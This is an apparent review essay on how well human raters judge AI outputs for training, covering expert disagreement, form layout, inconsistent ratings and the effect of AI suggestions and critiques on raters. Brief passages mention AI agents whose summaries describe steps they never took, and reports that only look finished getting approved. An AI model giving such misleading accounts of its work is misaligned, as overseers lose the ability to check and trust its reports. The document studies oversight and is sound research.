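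The researchers examined records of 96 web tasks. Agents averaged about 12 steps per task, but only about three held evidence a person would need to verify the answer. The others included failed attempts, repeated searches and page loading. Labelling the records took about 20 hours, or some 12 minutes per task. A rater would not need to label every step, but could still spend much of a 15-minute limit finding the relevant ones.

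Shorter records of an agent's work can leave out the evidence raters need to check its answer. A link may open a page without the filters the agent used, and a summary may describe a filter that the agent never applied. Zhang and colleagues built an AI tool that picks out the relevant pages, but most raters don't have a tool like this.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that an AI grader without the decisive evidence has to rely on its prior beliefs and may penalise valid approaches it does not know. The same probably applies to people. A rater who expects agents to succeed will tend to approve a report they cannot check, so training on such verdicts can reward work that only looks finished.

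Raters can make mistakes even when they have a record to consult. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 agent runs that other annotators had labelled successful and rejected eight. In one rejected run, the agent was supposed to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. The sample is small, so the true share of wrong approvals could plausibly be from about 14% to 44%, and nobody checked the expert's own verdicts.

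Citations are a similar case because they offer evidence that raters may not look at. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on AI answers with web sources, using the extended Bradley–Terry formula that separates style from model strength. Citations that supported a claim had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27. Among the researchers who voted on SciArena, supporting citations had a weight of 0.155, while irrelevant or contradictory ones counted against an answer (−0.154). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found that people comparing answers to research questions penalised mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list. Knowing the field may help people notice bad citations, but researchers may also care more about sources.

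Good evidence can sometimes replace expertise. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two authors graded AI answers to legal questions with the official answer and the relevant documents in front of them. They agreed closely (kappa 0.88), and the task did not require specialist legal training. However, few training prompts come with an official answer.

*LMR-BENCH* (2025) found that automated tests judged AI-written research code more accurately than human annotators did. When the annotators disagreed with an AI grader, they had nearly always accepted code that the grader rejected.

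Raters who know that both programs run still have to choose between them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that 41% of comparisons were near-ties on BigCodeArena, where voters see the code and the result of running it, compared with 17.6% on Chatbot Arena. The paper suggests that voters also weigh readability, maintainability, efficiency and interface design. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) treats the amount of commenting and the division of a program into modules as matters of preference, because the program works either way.

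### How well experts agree

Hiring experts works best when they share a standard and can see the evidence. SciArena comes close to meeting both conditions. Its first 102 voters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and attended an hour of training, and the AI answers cited the papers they relied on. When a second expert from a closely related field judged 400 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the first 82% of the time (kappa 0.76). Agreement ranged from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. Experts who judged the same comparison again at least two weeks later repeated their choice 94% of the time, so their disagreements with one another seem to reflect stable differences in opinion more than carelessness.

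*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed about 61,000 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an AI answer about health met a written criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because they said yes 77% of the time, even random answers at that rate would have produced disagreement in only about 35% of cases. Disagreement ranged from 19% for criteria on hedging to 30% for criteria on asking the user for more context.

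Agreement among a few experts can also depend on who they are, so a developer who hires only one pair may think a standard is settled when other experts would disagree. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the author and two independent clinicians judged whether AI answers showed appropriate uncertainty. The author and one clinician gave the same verdict on 47 of 50 answers (kappa 0.88). The two clinicians agreed with each other much less (kappa 0.47), and one approved 52% of the answers while the other approved 70%.

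Even experts who agree may share a mistake. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), people and language models labeled research material, and an independent expert chose between their labels without knowing the source of each. For one label, "Inquiry and Deep Questions", the expert endorsed 65% of the models' disputed choices and 23% of the people's. The people had applied the label too narrowly.

### Three psychiatrists

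The clearest warning about expert ratings comes from mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four AI models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. They first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together. They then scored each reply alone on eight qualities from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it.

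The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. The ICC ranged from 0.087 for whether a reply was clear about the limits of AI to 0.295 for active listening. By common guidelines, anything below 0.40 is poor.

Averaging more experts would raise the reliability of the scores, but slowly. If one rater's ICC is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

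k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With the pooled ICC of 0.269, the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.525. It would take nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75, the usual mark for excellent reliability. For ratings of clarity about AI's limits, it would take 32. Even then, the result would reliably estimate average opinion, which might not match any psychiatrist's view.

In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would drive people away before they sought help. Expert C stressed that a reply that suits one culture can be wrong for another. On the limits of AI, Expert C gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did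 not claim to be therapy.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects incompatible clinical philosophies. They doubt that more discussion would help, because it might produce conformity rather than independent judgment and there may be no correct answer. The scores look like preferences rather than errors, since the psychiatrists probably wouldn't take them back after rest and with all the facts. But they scored each reply only once, so the study couldn't measure how stable their views were, unlike SciArena, which collected repeat judgments.

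The low ICCs also overstate how much the experts would disagree when comparing replies. This version of the ICC counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, but such a difference, like the Bing judges' leniency, would mostly cancel out in a comparison. Expert C gave 92% of replies a 2 for clarity about AI's limits, while Expert A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. Expert C would therefore have called most pairs equal on this quality rather than reversing Expert A's choices.

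An ICC also falls when the items are very similar. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), a related measure of agreement was negative for four models whose behaviour hardly changed, even though raters agreed more about those models than about any others. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their average by about half a point. The difference would have been only slightly smaller if two of them had always given the same score and the third had been one point away.

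Other results suggest that the question raters are asked matters as much as their credentials. In the study of delusions, four raters reached an ICC of 0.82 when they judged which stage a model had reached in recognising the problem, but only 0.59 when they judged its recommendations. The raters in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) were psychology students rather than clinicians, and they had ICCs of at least 0.60 with a narrow coding scheme. But high agreement on a narrow question doesn't make it the right question to ask. A developer could raise agreement among the psychiatrists by asking only whether a reply states that it comes from an AI, but someone would still have to decide whether it should.

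Raters may also disagree partly because they lack information about the user. Expert B pointed out that raters have to imagine who will receive a reply, and may each imagine a different person. Disagreement was greatest on replies about hallucinations and suicide, where the right reply may depend heavily on facts about the user that no rater could see.

### As outputs outgrow their raters

When a model makes obvious mistakes, almost anyone can give useful feedback. As it improves, more of its remaining mistakes are ones that only specialists notice. An older experiment on search results shows how this can hide differences in quality. In *Examining the Limits of Crowdsourcing for Relevance Assessment*, Clough, Sanderson and colleagues asked an expert at the UK National Archives and 73 crowd workers to judge results from two search engines.

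| | Better engine | Worse engine |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant results, according to the expert | 81% | 51% |
| Relevant results, according to the crowd | 77% | 63% |
| Expert's satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.90 | 2.60 |
| Crowd's satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.18 | 4.08 |

The crowd workers identified the better engine, but they saw less than half the difference in relevance that the expert saw. Across queries, their judgments correlated with the expert's at 0.29 for the better engine and 0.60 for the worse one. Good results vary less, which may explain part of the drop, and a single expert is a weak standard for comparison. Still, Clough and colleagues doubted that crowd workers could reliably compare two good engines.

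*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in emotional support from a recent model, GPT-5.6. The model replied to Reddit posts in its default style, as a friend and as a therapist. Both personas were more soothing than the default, but the friend more often endorsed the poster's view of events or of other people, while the therapist more often offered another way to see the situation. Endorsement is sometimes deserved, but it can strengthen a mistaken and upsetting belief.

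Lay raters scored the three styles almost equally for helpfulness, at 2.73, 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. When the researchers asked them to look for endorsement, they identified by majority vote 18 of the 30 instances (60%) that two clinically trained raters had both found. They identified 86% of instances of soothing.

Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot, but the lay raters may only have been more reluctant to report endorsement. When each was absent, they reported endorsement 14% of the time and soothing 41% of the time. Their d′ was about 1.3 for both, so they could detect endorsement about as well as soothing. They apparently needed more evidence before reporting endorsement, perhaps because it was less common. The clinically trained raters also found endorsement hard to judge, with a kappa of only 0.40 between them.

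Experts are also scarce, and the hardest outputs need the most qualified ones. *DPO-F+* (2025), a study of AI feedback on code repairs, used human raters only for feedback on novice exercises. Its harder tasks came from real software projects and would have needed a much larger pool of qualified participants, so the researchers used AI graders instead.

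## Wording, scales and layout of the rating task

Raters who know the subject and can see the evidence may still answer differently when the wording or layout of the form changes. Survey researchers have documented such effects for decades. For example, people asked whether the government should forbid cigarette advertisements on television respond differently from people asked whether it should allow them. Kern, Eckman and colleagues note in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) that opinion questions are more prone to these effects than factual ones. Developers who ask which of two answers people prefer are usually asking for opinions.

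### One screen or two

The best controlled evidence comes from labelling tweets, not AI outputs. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 crowd workers to five versions of a form. All the workers read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and each version covered the same 3,000 tweets.

| Version of the form | Tweets called offensive | Tweets called hate speech |
|---|---|---|
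| Both labels on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Satisficing is a likely reason, since a rater who has ticked one box can leave the other blank without thinking about it, while a second screen requires an answer. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is also the most common design, because it takes the fewest clicks.

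Order also affected the labels. When workers went through all their tweets twice, they applied each label less often on the second pass, perhaps because they were tired. Kern and colleagues describe a larger effect in an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), where raters called 46.6% of tweets hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

The layout also affected models trained on the labels. For offensive language, models trained on the four multi-screen versions agreed closely with one another (0.86 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but the model trained on single-screen labels agreed less with them (0.68 to 0.75). Every version had different raters, so different raters alone don't explain the gap. The models for hate speech showed no such pattern.

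### Forced choices and left–right order

A form that offers only "A is better" and "B is better" records a preference even when the rater has none. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recount from survey research that adding a "don't know" option can dramatically change the distribution of answers. Forcing a choice could affect many comparisons of AI outputs. When Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, let raters call two AI answers equal, the raters did so in 31% of 500 comparisons, where they would otherwise have had to pick a winner.

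Raters who break ties at random add random error. A shared habit, such as picking the answer on the left, can do more harm. Suppose two models are equally good, 31% of comparisons are ties, and raters always settle ties by picking the left answer. A model that always appears on the left would win about 65% of comparisons. If the form shuffles the sides, each model wins about half, and the habit only adds random error.

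There is little evidence here that raters favour the answer on the left. Bansal and colleagues' raters chose the first (left-hand) answer in 32% of comparisons and the second in 37%. The same model wrote both answers, so neither position should have had better answers on average. Even if raters had no preference for either position, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six. For their AI annotator, Bansal and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the annotator's choice changed with the order. The same check would work on people, but it would require twice as many ratings.

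### Scores against head-to-head choices

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people may choose A over B yet give B a higher number. Bansal and colleagues looked for such reversals in judgments of AI answers. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for single answers, then checked whether the higher-scoring answer in each pair also won the head-to-head comparison.

The two formats disagreed on 59% of pairs. For 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners for only 14% of pairs, but that was about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

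Much of this may be ordinary disagreement between raters. Bansal and colleagues also compared one rater's head-to-head choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side had called the pair equal. Agreement was 62.7%, compared with 63.1% between the two formats under the same scoring, so changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the rater. Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment is better evidence of a format effect, because the same students judged every item in both formats and the disputed items mostly differed between them.

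Raters' explanations suggest how the rating format could affect their judgments. In one example, raters who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Raters who scored the answers separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

The format can also change which model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both from an AI annotator, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People then judged the picks against a reference model's answers. When they compared answers head-to-head, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When they scored the answers instead, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on scores.

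### A new screen for comparing summaries

Redesigning a form with raters' help doesn't guarantee better agreement. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, replaced a form that six trained raters at Google had used for six months. On the old form, raters picked the best of five summaries. On the new one, they ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked, and could highlight a word to see everywhere it appeared in the article and the summaries. Each form covered 500 articles, with three judgments per article. Average agreement (kappa) on the best summary fell from 0.59 to 0.46.

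The highlighter may not have caused the drop in agreement, since ranking several summaries is harder than picking one and the raters had no practice with the new form. Agreement was 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, which suggests that unfamiliarity explains part of the drop. To isolate the highlighter's effect, the researchers would have needed to keep the task the same and give only some raters the tool.

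All six raters said the highlighter was useful, but one of them never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect that some raters felt they had to praise the new form to keep their jobs. The form's logs of what raters did were more informative than the raters' opinions. How often a rater changed their top choice was related to how well raters agreed, so it might help identify difficult comparisons.

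### Vague criteria

Even with an ideal layout, raters can disagree about what the question means. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Showing a rater the same item twice would not expose the problem, because each rater could apply their own meaning consistently. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health replies similarly disagreed about what counted as being clear about AI's limits. Guidelines also vary widely, and Gooding and colleagues cite a review that found over 200 variations in terminology.

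A broad word can also lead raters to judge qualities that the developer did not mean to measure. *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues) analysed 5,372 comments from a study in which 637 people rated how harmful AI-generated images were. The reasons raters gave for perceiving harm included poor image quality, distorted faces and pictures that did not match the prompt. A safety model trained on such ratings might learn to penalise badly drawn images. The comments don't show how common these reasons were, since raters commented on only 17% of their ratings and a third of them left no comments. A controlled test would give some raters a precise definition of "harmful" and others only the word.

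### Answers without an opinion behind them

Raters may answer a question without having a stable opinion about it, which is a more basic problem than a form that distorts the opinion they have. Philip Converse, who studied public opinion, reported in 1964 that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no stable opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes and attribute them partly to a wish to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant.

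Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, a treatment attracts more support when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference holds some information about what the person values. But constructed preferences may do more damage in training than non-attitudes, because a cue that every rater sees can push all their preferences the same way.

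Ghafouri and colleagues argue that AI developers should check whether raters' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They looked for inconsistent answers in two datasets.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected the ratings in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* with a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants could not see the numerical score, and the researchers deliberately gave no guidelines on what made a reply good. Chen and colleagues found that people in this dataset rated longer answers higher. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to score 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful reply would be. Examples marked the ends of the scale, with a question about the weather at 0 and one about child trafficking at 100.

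Ghafouri and colleagues counted two scores as inconsistent if the same rater gave them to very similar material and they differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 pairs were inconsistent, as were 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM. The PRISM figure is probably too high, because only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical replies, and a rater may have good reason to score different replies differently.

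### The 44 repeated cases

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, reply and model were the same, but the scores differed by 35 points on average and by up to 90. When the prompt was "Hello", one rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
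| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as misreading | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that insurrection leaders can't be good people, scored 63 and 85 |

The paper classifies all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes and treats this as evidence for its scheme. But the result largely follows from the coding rule, because the researchers had decided that nobody could plausibly hold a stable preference about such exchanges. They acknowledge that the types are interpretations and that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently.

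In some of the 44 cases, the rater may have scored two identical replies side by side rather than at different times. After the opening message, PRISM showed each rater two replies sampled from the same model, and short replies can come out word for word the same. This would explain why the data contain two copies of an exchange as specific as the one about insurrection leaders.

Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50. Raters could not see the number, so they are unlikely to have hit the midpoint that often on purpose. If the slider started in the middle, some raters may have left it there. Kirk and colleagues warn that the slider adds some noise within each rater's scores because it demands more thought than a simple choice.

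Even if all 44 cases are real repeats, they show only that large swings happen. Ghafouri and colleagues classified only inconsistent cases, so the 57% they call non-attitudes is a share of those cases, not of all ratings.

### Same request, different wording

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, but one of the researchers judged that three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to a prompt asking how to override a nuclear reactor's controls and ignore the alarms, and 0 to a prompt asking how to maximise a reactor's power while suppressing automatic shutdown.

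A follow-up survey of 15 people adds little. The researchers report that average scores shifted by about 18 points between wordings but that only two participants (13%) changed a score by 15 points or more, and these figures are hard to reconcile.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain such swings. They report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks and scored clear cases consistently. The inconsistencies also varied with wording and type of content, which would not be expected if carelessness were the only cause.

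The first reply rules out only gross carelessness. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed any of three attention checks, and the remaining raters rated clearly harmful prompts 92 on average and clearly harmless ones 6.6. But a rater who is inattentive on one prompt in ten still has a 73% chance of being attentive at all three checks.

Random lapses explain the results for some prompts better than for others. Raters gave the first reactor prompt an average of 80 and the second 65. Lapses should affect both about equally, so the wording probably mattered, although some raters may have read "maximise power" as a less dangerous request. On a pair about finding security flaws in software, the averages were almost the same (48 and 49), yet 22% of raters scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart. Lapses could explain those gaps as well as constructed preferences could.

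### Whether inconsistent raters are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues' most consequential claim is that inconsistency biases the labels. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency ratio = variance of scores within a theme / average variance in random sets of the same size

Raters with ratios below the median scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm than the other raters. Across raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive.

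A ceiling effect could produce the same pattern. Suppose a rater scores nine prompts 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, and the five most harmful belong to one theme. The ratio is 0.33. A stricter rater ranks the prompts the same way but scores each one 30 points higher, up to the maximum of 100. The top three prompts then all get 100, and the ratio falls to 0.15. The stricter rater looks more than twice as consistent, though neither rater has made a random mistake.

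The prompts within a theme also differ in how harmful they are, so a rater who carefully separates mild from serious requests will have high variance and may look inconsistent. A better test would compare each rater's scores for the same prompt on different days and check whether strict raters were still more consistent when their scores were well below 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but the figure from their simulation is about 11%. They repeatedly drew five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two.

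Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts, where the majority verdict flips easily, so the share of flipped verdicts would probably be lower in ordinary data. The simulation also had no comparison with removing half of the raters at random, which would flip some verdicts too.

The flips show that the choice of raters matters, but not which verdicts are right. Ghafouri and colleagues do not settle whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, would improve reward models. If the ratio partly measures how finely people distinguish degrees of harm, a filter based on it could remove some of the best raters.

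## AI suggestions shown to the rater

A rating form can also show the rater an AI's opinion of the output. Developers have good reason to include it, because AI can supply knowledge and evidence that raters lack. But a rater who has seen the AI's opinion no longer gives an independent judgment. The main danger is automation bias, which led some of the pathologists in the time-pressure experiment to abandon correct estimates for an AI's wrong ones.

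| Form of AI help | What the rater gains | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| A pre-filled label or score | Speed, since confirming takes one click | An answer that the rater reached before seeing the AI's |
| A critique of the output | Notice of faults the rater would have missed | The rater's own choice of where to look |
| A summary of the evidence | Less searching | A separate search that might find what the AI left out |
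| A chatbot the rater consults privately | Any of these | Any of these checks, without knowing it |

Raters who judge independently can catch an AI's faults, but they may miss them if they see its suggestion first. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between job candidates. They showed little bias on their own, but followed severely biased AI recommendations about 90% of the time.

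### Checking a pre-filled value

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) studied pre-filled labels in an experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The worker marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

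Half of the workers had to type the right value whenever they rejected a figure. These workers accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall (68%, against 66% for workers who only had to click). The extra typing seems to have made them more reluctant to report errors without making them worse at spotting them.

Both scores are unimpressive, since a worker who rejected every figure would have scored 57%. Workers caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that did not follow the definitions in the instructions, although every screen repeated those definitions.

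A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small, or workers may already have been doing their best. Workers also treated the AI's later figures much the same whether the first three they saw were wrong or correct.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, sceptics were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. Scepticism improved accuracy overall because four of the seven figures were wrong. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same sceptics might have scored worse than the enthusiasts.

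Every worker saw AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them. *Bias in the Loop* cites earlier work by Fort and Sagot (2010), who found that people make more systematic errors with pre-filled labels and more random errors when labelling on their own. Systematic errors are worse for training data because averaging doesn't remove them.

### Harsh grades from an AI

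How much people trust a suggestion may also depend on who they think made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's exercise that had been graded 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, others that an AI had. The grade was either too harsh, for work that deserved an 8, or too lenient, for work that deserved a 2. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right, so finding the fair grade took little expertise.

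When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.59 points away. After adjusting for the teachers' background and region, the difference between the groups was 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague group's average distance from the fair grade. When the suggested grade was too lenient, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI.

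Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* says teachers were less likely to correct a harsh AI grade, but the experiment measured how far their grades ended up from the fair grade, not how many teachers left the harsh grade of 5 unchanged. An unchanged 5 would have been 3 points from the fair grade, and teachers on average removed about half of that error under either label. The finding on lenient grades is also less certain than it sounds, because the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

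Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. But teachers later rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both cases, and only the size of the gap changed. They may also have chosen those ratings to justify the grades they had just given. The extra deference to AI was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

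Grading a student's answer is much like scoring an AI output. If the result carries over, raters may be slower to correct an unfairly harsh score when it comes from an AI than when it comes from a colleague.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found the opposite problem. They had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability of an abnormality. Measured against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved by copying it.

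Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates 18% closer to them, but did not make them more accurate on average. To find out why, the researchers fitted a model of how people combine two sources of evidence:

final log-odds = b × AI evidence + d × own log-odds

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent. AI evidence is the amount by which the AI's estimate should shift the log-odds. Someone who correctly combined the AI evidence, weighted by b, with their own estimate, weighted by d, would have b and d both equal to 1. Agarwal and colleagues call it "automation bias" when b is greater than d and "automation neglect" when b is less than d. They estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, a clear case of automation neglect.

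Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, and the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by four. The radiologist should then raise the estimate to 50%, but with the estimated weights raises it only to 30%.

Underweighting alone would still have brought some improvement, because the radiologist in this example moves in the right direction. In fact, AI estimates helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent but did harm when it was uncertain. The researchers trace the harm to a second mistake, which they call signal dependence neglect. Radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray.

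Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance at 60%, while the AI estimates 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, the radiologist treats it as further evidence of an abnormality and, with the estimated weights, goes up to 67%. But the AI's estimate probably already reflects the same shadow. If it does and is still only 30%, the radiologist may have reason to go down. The radiologists' behaviour fits this account. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, they tended to raise their own where the correct calculation would have lowered it.

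A rater who reads an answer and then an AI critique of it could make the same mistake as the AI. If both react to the same suspicious sentence, the critique adds less information than a second opinion from someone who checked a different source.

### How both errors can occur

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the advice differed greatly in quality. Every suggested grade in the teacher experiment was wrong, so teachers who gave the suggestions any weight relied on them too much. The radiologists' AI was better than most of the radiologists, so giving it only a small weight was a mistake. Someone who always moved halfway towards the AI's answer would therefore look too trusting in the teacher experiment and too sceptical in the radiologist experiment.

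The form of the advice may also matter. A teacher can accept a suggested grade of 5 as it is, while a radiologist still has to combine a suggested probability with their own estimate. Radiologists who have read thousands of X-rays may also hold firmer views than an online worker looking at an unfamiliar table.

The same people can accept wrong AI suggestions and reject correct ones in one sitting, as the workers in *Bias in the Loop* did with figures. More suspicion would have led them to accept fewer wrong figures but reject more correct ones. To reduce both errors, people need a way to tell when the AI is right.

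### Warnings about AI mistakes

Telling raters that the AI can be wrong takes almost no effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments on an invented medical task. Participants decided whether a patient had a fictional disease by judging whether an image contained more light or dark cells. An AI gave advice on 60 images and was wrong on ten, always those with the same mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

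In the first experiment, participants made errors on 13% of the ten images if they had read that 20% of the AI's advice was wrong, 20% if they had read that 80% of it was correct, and 29% if they had read neither statement. The difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant, so the results don't establish that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced the error rate on such images from about 30% to 17%.

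The third experiment repeated that general warning and added a group that worked without AI throughout. The table shows error rates on the mix of colours that the AI always got wrong.

| Group | While the AI gave advice | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI and warning | 32% | 15% |
| Warning, no AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning hardly helped while the AI was on, and people with AI made about eight times as many errors on these images as people without it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning did protect people once the AI was off, because the warned group then did not do significantly worse than the group that had never used it. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the evidence for lasting protection is weak.

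More than 80% of participants with AI said they had noticed it make errors, and these participants estimated its error rate at about 20% on average, close to the true 17%. They still followed it on images that people without AI nearly always got right.

### Critiques that catch more bugs

Unaided raters miss a great deal, which is an argument against hiding AI opinions from them altogether, even though these results might suggest doing so. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to point out errors in code. The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that they would know what CriticGPT should find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, although the contractors had several years of programming experience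 and took about 50 minutes per review.

The researchers then gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a pre-filled draft. Contractors often deleted some of the comments but less often added their own. The finished reviews covered serious problems much better than reviews by unaided contractors, and about as well as CriticGPT alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own reviews, but more than those by unaided contractors. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing some of the AI's false alarms.

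Longer critiques pointed out more real bugs but also more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance by changing how much their search method favoured long critiques, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" describes a test in which a version of CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and marked it down substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. The comparison overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Some reviewers may also have deferred to a convincing but mistaken critique. To measure that, an experiment would have to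 include critiques known to be false and count how often reviewers accepted them.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may remove some human biases but add "new consistent biases" to the labels. They did not train a model on the assisted ratings to see whether it improved. The experiment used short pieces of code and a critic based on GPT-4, so its results are weak evidence of how well current models would review the work of an AI agent.

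### Evidence without a verdict

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having raters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether another kind of help could avoid this. Its raters checked single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, a task much closer to AI feedback than reading X-rays or emissions tables.

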